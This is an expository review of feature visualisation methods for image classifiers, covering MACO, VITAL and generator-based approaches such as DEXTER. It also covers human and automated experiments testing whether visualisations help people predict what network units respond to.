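*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO because Fourier scaling gave poor images on newer networks. When the team used Fourier scaling to visualise all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer (ViT), the images had much more fine detail than photographs. They had not seen this in older networks such as VGG.

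Each wave in an image has a strength and a phase, which determines where its bright and dark bands fall. MACO fixes the strengths and searches only over the phases:

1. Measure the strength of every wave in a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and take the average rₖ for each wave k.
2. Choose a random phase φₖ for each wave.
3. Build an image from waves with strengths rₖ and phases φₖ.
4. Add random noise, enlarge a random crop (on average a quarter of the image) and compute the gradient of the unit's activation for each phase.
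5. Adjust the phases and return to step 3, for 256 steps in all.

Fel and colleagues left the phases free because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. They made 500 class visualisations for each of three networks and compared MACO with Fourier scaling and a search over pixels. Both baselines used ten kinds of random transformation.

| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
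|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from photographs of the class in the network's own layers (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier scaling | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Pixel search | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier scaling | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| | Pixel search | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Transferability, averaged over six other classifiers (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
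| | Fourier scaling | 40% | 40% | 38% |

The distance in the network's own layers is a version of the processing test, although Fel and colleagues call it a plausibility score. The other two scores match none of the four tests of faithfulness. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images using features from a separate classifier, so it measures realism. Transferability is the share of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class. A low share could mean that the images are poor, or that they accurately show quirks of the network they came from.

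Another experiment on FlexiViT separated the effect of the fixed strengths from that of the random transformations. Without any transformations, fixing the strengths lowered the class score only from 12.4 to 11.7. It brought the images slightly closer to photographs in the network's layers (from 736 to 707) but made FID slightly worse (from 313 to 325). Adding noise and crops to MACO then improved both measures much more, to 618 and 208, but cut the class score to 5.05. Much of the realism therefore comes from combining the fixed strengths with strong transformations. MACO still had a better class score than the full Fourier recipe, which reached only 3.22.

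### What fixed frequencies hide

A linear unit shows which information about a network MACO can convey. Let wₖ and θₖ be the strength and phase of wave k in the unit's weights. Ignoring constants and the random transformations, the activation is

a = Σₖ wₖ rₖ cos(φₖ − θₖ)

This is largest when φₖ = θₖ for every wave, whatever the values of wₖ. The image therefore shows the phases of the weights but not their strengths. The strengths of the waves in the image come from ImageNet.

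In the earlier two-frequency example, a = x₁ + 3x₂, natural images had typical strengths of 1 for the coarse part and 0.1 for the fine part. MACO fixes these strengths and optimises only the signs, so the best image is (1, 0.1). If the weight on fine detail fell from 3 to 0.03, the image would be the same, although the unit would barely respond to fine detail. If the weight became −3, the image would be (1, −0.1). A low-pass filter would give the same image for weights of 3 and −3, whereas MACO gives different images, but with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

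When a wave has no effect on a unit, wₖ is zero and the wave's phase keeps its random starting value. The wave still appears at its full natural strength, so MACO can show detail that is irrelevant to the unit. Fel and colleagues partly address this with a transparency map, which averages the pixel gradients over the whole search and fades out the regions where they were small. The map can hide irrelevant regions, but it can't remove irrelevant fine detail from a region that affects the unit.

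### Matching the activations of photographs

The method in *VITAL*, also called VITAL, doesn't maximise activation at all, but matches activations to those of reference images. For a class, these are 50 random training photographs with that label. For a unit in the middle of the network, they are the 50 patches of training photographs that activate it most, each from a different photograph. The method then works as follows:

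1. Pass the reference images through the network and record the activations of each channel in several layers.
2. Sort each channel's activations from lowest to highest and average the sorted lists over the reference images.
3. Pass the current synthetic image through the network and rank each channel's activations in the same way.
4. Compare the lowest activation with the lowest reference value, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, and add up the squared differences.
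5. Change the pixels to reduce this total, with small penalties on total variation and pixel size, and return to step 3.

Suppose a channel detects dogs' ears at four positions. The synthetic image gives activations of 9, 1, 8 and 7, and the reference values are 0, 1, 2 and 6. The targets for the four positions are then 6, 0, 2 and 1, so the search keeps one strong ear and weakens the other two. This prevents the repetition common in feature visualisations. But because the method treats each channel separately and ignores position, an image can contain the right amounts of ear and eye in an impossible arrangement. *VITAL* attributes the distorted structure of its Persian cat image to this loss of local detail.

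For units in the middle of the network, the method also multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit, calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation. For instance, photographs that excite a beak detector may also contain grass. Channels for grass would be active in those photographs but have little relevance to the detector, so the weighting makes the search less likely to draw grass.

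The main results for classes do not use these weights. With the weights added, the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed little beyond the cap and the colour of its spores, which suggests that the classifier ignores the stem. *VITAL* presents this as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness, so its standard class images are more readable but less faithful than the weighted ones.

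| Network | Method | Share the network assigns to the intended class | FID in the network's own features | Share CLIP names correctly (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% (69.1%) |
| | MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| ConvNeXt | VITAL | 99.97% | 3.9 | 63.5% (65.7%) |
| | MACO | 66.1% | 62.6 | 7.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | VITAL | 99.9% | 0.27 | 58.7% (70.6%) |
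| | MACO | 9.2% | 1.80 | 9.3% |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.8% | 126 | 68.2% (64.8%) |
| | MACO | 44.3% | 947 | 3.9% |
| ViT-L-32 | VITAL | 89.6% | 147 | 56.0% (65.8%) |
| | MACO | 24.9% | 2,319 | 17.5% |

The first score is closest to the activation test, except that the intended class must also rank above all the others. The second applies the processing test to one late layer. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text, so its score measures how recognisable an image is, not how faithful.

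The gap between the methods may be partly due to how the researchers ran MACO. Fel and colleagues reported that six other classifiers recognised MACO's ResNetV2 images 91% of the time on average. In this comparison, ResNet-50 recognised MACO images of its own classes only 29% of the time, and 2% at a higher resolution. The networks and settings differ, but the discrepancy is large enough to justify caution about the MACO baseline.

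For 90 units in the middle of ResNet-50, *VITAL* compared synthetic images with the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. A random VITAL image activated the unit more than a random one of these photographs in 56% of pairs, against 26% for MACO and 31% for Fourier scaling. MACO and Fourier scaling both maximise activation, which is what this test measures, so it is surprising that their images usually activated the units less than the photographs did. In *Exemplary Natural Images*, visualisations excited units much more strongly than photographs did. The two methods may not have performed as well as they can in the VITAL comparison.

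### The circularity objection

VITAL minimises the difference between its images' activations and those of photographs, so a small difference afterwards mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The same objection applies less strongly to MACO, which fixes the frequencies but not the activations. *VITAL* acknowledges that FID is aligned with its objective, but argues that the gap between it and other methods is still substantial. However, one would expect a large gap if only one method optimises for the score.

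The paper also compares VITAL with DeepInversion, an older method that matches simpler statistics of the activations while maximising the class score. On ResNet-50, DeepInversion had a better FID than VITAL (35.8 against 58.8), and the network assigned all of DeepInversion's images to the intended class. However, CLIP classified only 29.9% of them correctly, against 66.6% of VITAL's. An image can therefore produce activations similar to those of photographs without being recognisable to another model.

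A fairer processing test would match activations in some layers and measure similarity only in others. The measurement would not be fully independent, because the layers of a network depend on one another, but an image would be less likely to score well just because it was optimised to match the layers being measured. *VITAL* reports that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet-50 is enough for good images, so the middle blocks would be a natural choice for measuring similarity.

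Another experiment in the paper shows how much the images depend on the reference photographs. The researchers added 5, 10 or 20 photographs of other classes to the reference set. ResNet-50 still assigned at least 99.8% of the resulting images to the intended class, but with 20 unrelated photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The images changed considerably even though the network was the same, and ResNet-50's accuracy did not reflect the change.

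### Searching a generator

A learned generator turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used generators trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. They froze the generator G and searched for the code

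y∗ = argmax over y of [ a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

with λ = 0.005. At each step, they passed the gradient back from the unit through the image and the generator to the code, and changed only the code. They also limited each number in the code to the range that photographs normally produce.

They tested CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a scene classifier and a video classifier, and compared the images by eye with those from earlier methods. They chose the settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable the image was. Image quality was highest for CaffeNet, the network the generator had learned to invert, lower for GoogLeNet and lower still for ResNet-50. A worse image of a ResNet-50 unit may therefore reflect a mismatch between the network and the generator rather than a property of the unit.

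Later methods search for text that steers a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image in steps. In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) adjust the numbers that represent the words of a prompt, using new starting noise for each adjustment so that the finished prompt works for many images. They argue that earlier generators could show only what their own training data contained, and that text gives much wider control. A diffusion model has the same limitation in principle, but its training data are far more varied. For a robust ResNet-50, the images for "padlock" showed a pattern of wood and no padlock. This is a good sign, since a generator that only illustrated the class name would have drawn a padlock.

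Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for actual words instead. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from that sentence, and the classifier's gradient adjusts the choice of words. They call the method data-free because the user doesn't need to supply training photographs, although the language model and Stable Diffusion both learned from very large datasets.

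The experiment compared four kinds of prompt on 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images per class. The classifier relies on spurious features, such as a typical background, in 15 of the classes and on core features of the object in the other 15. The score is the average number of images out of 100 that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Prompt | Spurious features | Core features |
|---|---|---|
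| DEXTER's words | 63.0 | 87.9 |
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Caption based on DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |

For classes with core features, using the class name as the prompt worked almost as well as DEXTER. An image of a tiger made from the word "tiger" contains no information about the classifier, so a high score on this test is very weak evidence of faithfulness. DEXTER's 20-point lead on spurious features is better evidence that its search extracted information from the network, though the scores varied widely between classes.

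### Detail that the unit ignores

Nguyen and colleagues argue that synthesis can show whether a "lawn mower" neuron responds to grass. A photograph of a mower on a lawn leaves the question open, but they would be more confident that the neuron responds to grass if a synthesised image contained it. This inference is weak if the generator has learned to produce mowers and grass together. In the extreme case, the generator can't produce a mower without grass, so the image would include a lawn even if the neuron responded only to the mower.

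This is the main reason Fel and colleagues avoid learned generators. They write that one cannot separate the network's contribution from the generator's, and they left generators out of their comparison because such methods would inevitably score well on realism. *VITAL* makes a similar criticism, although its own reference photographs can also bring in a background, at least for class images without relevance weights.

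Experiments can partly separate the two contributions. One could paint over the grass in the finished image and measure whether the activation falls. In a related check, Carnemolla and colleagues added the most prominent visual cue from each of their written explanations to the prompt and found that the classifier's activation rose. This suggests that the classifier responds to those cues, but the check can't identify which other details in the images have no effect on the activation.

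They also tested whether a misleading start would bias the result, for example by starting the search for "tiger" with the word "lion". The search consistently recovered features of the right class, which shows that the starting prompt has little influence. However, the generator could still add its own typical details to every picture of a tiger.

### Tests on altered networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their images reflected the neurons or the generator. They trained three new networks, each to recognise 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and rearranging them for one network, swapping their colours for another, and blurring them for the third. Although the generator had learned only from ordinary photographs, it produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail for the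 altered classes, and mostly normal images for the ordinary ones.

This is the best evidence in favour of learned generators, because it is a form of the model-change test and the generator could not have supplied the alterations. It shows that a strong prior need not hide what the network has learned. But the alterations were large and affected every photograph in a class, and the paper gives no measure of how much the images changed. The generator's bias towards normal pictures might still hide a subtle fault.

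They also visualised networks with poor accuracy. One that had memorised a tenth of ImageNet, and classified only 20.2% of new photographs correctly, gave recognisable images, though worse than those from a normal network with 57.4% accuracy. In a separate network, images were blurry early in training and became clearer as accuracy rose. The images for "swimming trunks" first showed people against a blue ocean and only later the clothing. Visualising a network as it trains is close to running a weight randomisation test in reverse.

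Carnemolla and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 classifiers to tell people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59, one on balanced data and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. A language model wrote a report on each class from captions of 50 synthesised images. The reports for the biased classifier mentioned a slight excess of men in the younger class and a predominance of women in the older one, while those for the balanced classifier found no significant gender bias.

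The reports thus changed in the right direction, but those on the biased classifier also included claims of skin-tone biases that the researchers had not planted. The report on its older class even described the people in the images as predominantly youthful, although the images were chosen because the classifier put those people in their fifties. This may reflect the kind of faces Stable Diffusion tends to generate, but the classifier or the captions could also be responsible.

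Neither Fel and colleagues nor *VITAL* reports a test on altered or randomised networks, but VITAL's method makes part of the outcome predictable for its standard class images. In ResNet-50, it matches only layers before the one that computes the class scores, and it selects its reference photographs by label alone. If someone rewired the last layer so that the "dog" output responded to cats, VITAL would still produce an image of a dog. The image shows how the earlier layers represent photographs of dogs, which may be useful, but it does not explain the "dog" output.

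Randomising the whole network might not change the image enough either, because VITAL might still reproduce the colours and textures of its reference photographs, as texture synthesis with an untrained VGG network does. The image should change more in the version for units in the middle of the network, because there the network determines both the reference patches and the relevance weights.

### Responses to unusual inputs

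A prior taken from known data can also hide how a unit responds to anything else. The invented feather detector, for example, responds even more strongly to very strong stripes than to feathers. Under VITAL, the reference patches would all show feathers, so the image would too. MACO would probably also show feathers, because it could not make the stripes much stronger than they are in photographs.

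The same applies to planted faults, such as the smiley face that makes a network classify an image as a bullfrog. If the auditor's photographs of bullfrogs contain no smiley faces, VITAL's targets for any channel that detects the face will be close to zero, and the search will remove the face from the visualisation. That would defeat the main purpose of a feature visualisation for an auditor who has never seen the trigger. A generator is less restrictive, because the search still rewards a smiley face if the generator can produce one.

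Fel and colleagues concede that informative visualisations, including those that expose spurious features, may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images, and that such visualisations might score worse on the paper's metrics.

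## Do feature visualisations help people predict what a unit responds to?

Feature visualisations help people predict which photographs will activate a unit, but in the main human experiments, photographs that strongly activate the unit helped at least as much. In the first of these experiments, people chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. A later experiment tested the main argument for feature visualisations, that they isolate what causes a unit to respond, and found no advantage over photographs.

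### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine images that strongly activate a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that activate it very little. These reference images were either visualisations made with the recipe of Olah and colleagues or ImageNet photographs. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and chose the one they thought activated the channel strongly.

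Ten people took part in the first experiment. Without reference images they did little better than chance, so the visualisations raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points and the photographs by roughly 40. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this gain "explanation utility", the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

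In a second experiment, 23 people were 72% accurate with visualisations and 91% accurate with photographs, a wider gap. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was about 64% with a visualisation and 73% with a photograph. The advantage of photographs is therefore more certain than the exact figure of 82%.

These results are evidence about faithfulness because the unit's responses determine the right answer, so a clear and convincing image of the wrong thing would not help people choose. If people who see an image predict better than a proper comparison group, the image must contain some true information about the unit.

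Accuracy was only slightly higher on channels that Olah and colleagues had picked out as particularly interpretable than on random channels, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who knew about neural networks also did not do significantly better than people who didn't.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as reference images when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good answer if the claim is about photographs, but people can also succeed at the task with a wrong explanation of the unit. If a unit responds only to grass, someone who sees nine photographs of cows on grass may conclude that it detects cows, and will still correctly choose a tenth such photograph.

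### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argued that synthesis avoids this mistake because it can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered. In one copy, they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered the activation least. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the channel more.

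Each of five groups of 50 online participants saw a different kind of reference image. The two lead authors also did every version of the task to estimate the best performance one could expect.

| Reference images | Online participants | Lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| Nine visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four visualisations | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
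| None | 60% | 62% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68% for visualisations.) Guessing would again give 50%, but people reached 60% without any information about the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63%, as did always choosing the one whose covered patch had less contrast. Visualisations improved accuracy by about seven points over no reference images, and by only four over these simple rules, which ignore the channel.

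The results neither support nor refute the claim that synthesis gives people a better understanding of causes than photographs do. The margins of error allow a difference of roughly five points in either direction, which is large compared with the total benefit of seven points. The blurred photographs also show which part matters, without any synthesis, and they were no more helpful than ordinary photographs. So either isolating the cause helps people little, or this task is not sensitive enough to detect the benefit. The covered square had a fixed size and shape, so it could not always hide exactly the feature that mattered, and people tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation.

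There is weak evidence for synthesis. Photographs had a clear advantage in the first task, where knowing what usually appears together is enough, and Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reproduced that result with online participants. The advantage disappeared in the occlusion task, where people have to know which part matters. But the lead authors still did better with photographs, and any difference between methods will look small when none of them helps much. A more direct test would use photographs that separate things that usually appear together, such as cows on sand and grass without cows. In that test, a visualisation that isolates grass should help people more than photographs of cows on grass.

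### Unfaithful or unreadable?

When people fail to predict what a unit responds to, the visualisation may contain false or incomplete information, or it may contain the right information in a form they can't use, as with the linear neuron. Prediction accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how far participants agreed with one another. Kappa is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The average was 0.33 between people who saw photographs, 0.28 between people who saw no reference images, and 0.14 between people who saw visualisations. If the visualisations had been clear but misleading, people should have tended to make the same mistakes, so the low agreement suggests that different people saw different things in them. This fits what some participants said after the earlier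 experiment, that the visualisations were exhausting to understand. But people might also guess in different ways if an image carried little information, so this evidence is far from conclusive.

A computer program could help to separate the two explanations. One could train it on the visualisations of many units and those units' activations on photographs, then test whether it can predict the activations of new units from their visualisations. If it succeeded where people failed, the information would be in the images and the problem would be that people have trouble reading it. If it also failed, it would be more likely that the images lack the information, though a better program might still succeed.

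### Newer and larger networks

The experiments so far tested one recipe on one old network, so as evidence about the method in general they are now mainly of historical interest. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

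Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to predict. With photographs as reference images, people were right around 80% of the time for every network, and they did worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than visualisations for every network on which the researchers compared the two. They made no visualisations for the transformers because they found no method they considered sound. People using visualisations also tended to do worse on networks that classify more accurately.

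Part of that decline may be due to the method for generating the images, which researchers had tuned mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted only the number of steps and the strength of the regulariser that makes the images differ from one another. Fel and colleagues later found that Fourier scaling gives poor images on newer networks, so a different regulariser might have helped people more.

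People predicted units' responses from visualisations significantly better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, although photographs were still far more useful. This supports the advice of Gathers and colleagues to visualise adversarially trained networks. It is better evidence than their activation scores because it shows that people learned more about the units from the images.

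The most worrying result is that accuracy with visualisations fell close to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply, when the researchers made the test photographs slightly less extreme. For an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP, they replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate the unit more than 99% of the others do. Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's extreme activations need not reveal how it behaves in between, and here people had trouble even slightly below the maximum. A visualisation that helps someone recognise the photographs that activate a unit most may therefore be of little use for the photographs a network usually processes.

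The choice task also inflates scores. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range, which should reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The weakly activating references still showed what the unit did not respond to, so people could rule out the test photograph that resembled them.

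The transformer's units are easier to predict than ResNet-50's when measured against these baselines instead of 50%, which reverses the order that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reported. A baseline of 50% is too low whenever people see weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones. But this flaw doesn't account for the whole benefit of visualisations, because people in the earlier experiment did better than chance even when they saw only one strongly activating image and couldn't answer by elimination.

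### Automated judges

Human experiments are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers adjusted to match human judgements. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test photograph q and a set of reference images E. With q⁺ and E⁺ for the strongly activating images and q⁻ and E⁻ for the weakly activating ones, the program computes

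d = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and converts d into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−αd))

The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such choices. Suppose that in one choice q⁺ has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.4. Then d is 0.25. The paper gives α = 0.16, but p could not exceed 0.66 with that value, because d is at most 4. The reported scores reach 0.99, so the program presumably divides d by 0.16 instead of multiplying by it, which makes p about 0.83 in the example.

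With photographs as reference images, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. The 0.80 is close to the highest value that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the score to pick untested units, and 236 new participants found the high-scoring ones easier and the low-scoring ones harder than random units, as predicted. With feature visualisations as reference images, the correlation across networks was 0.95.

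This close agreement suggests that people solve the task largely by comparing how the images look. The score is therefore a good substitute for human participants, but it can't be used to distinguish an unfaithful image from an unreadable one. A visualisation that shows the right feature in a form unlike any photograph may get a low score for much the same reason that people struggle with it.

The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as the references. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. But a high score does not mean that a unit has learned anything useful. The average score of a ResNet-50 was above chance before training, peaked after one pass through the data and then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that units early in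 training detect simple things such as colours, which are easy to recognise, and that more complex features later replace them. They also warn that optimising networks for the score may produce ones that score well but remain hard for people to understand.

### Asking where and what

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating a wrong option. In one, people click where they think a feature is active in a new photograph, and in the other, they describe the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

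Participants scored well above the chance level of 50 when locating features. The typical score was 86 for an ordinary supervised transformer and 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels. These scores provide little evidence about how much the synthesised MACO images helped, because everyone also saw nine photographs and heatmaps that marked where the feature was active, and could have ignored the MACO image entirely. The researchers scored the clicks against a saliency map, so the result also depends partly on how faithful that map is, although a second saliency method gave broadly the same order of models.

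Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, asked people to name the main object, person or text in synthesised images for ten CLIP neurons. This measures whether an image is recognisable, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of prediction. The difference matters because, in Colin and colleagues' study, people were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features but worst at locating those features.
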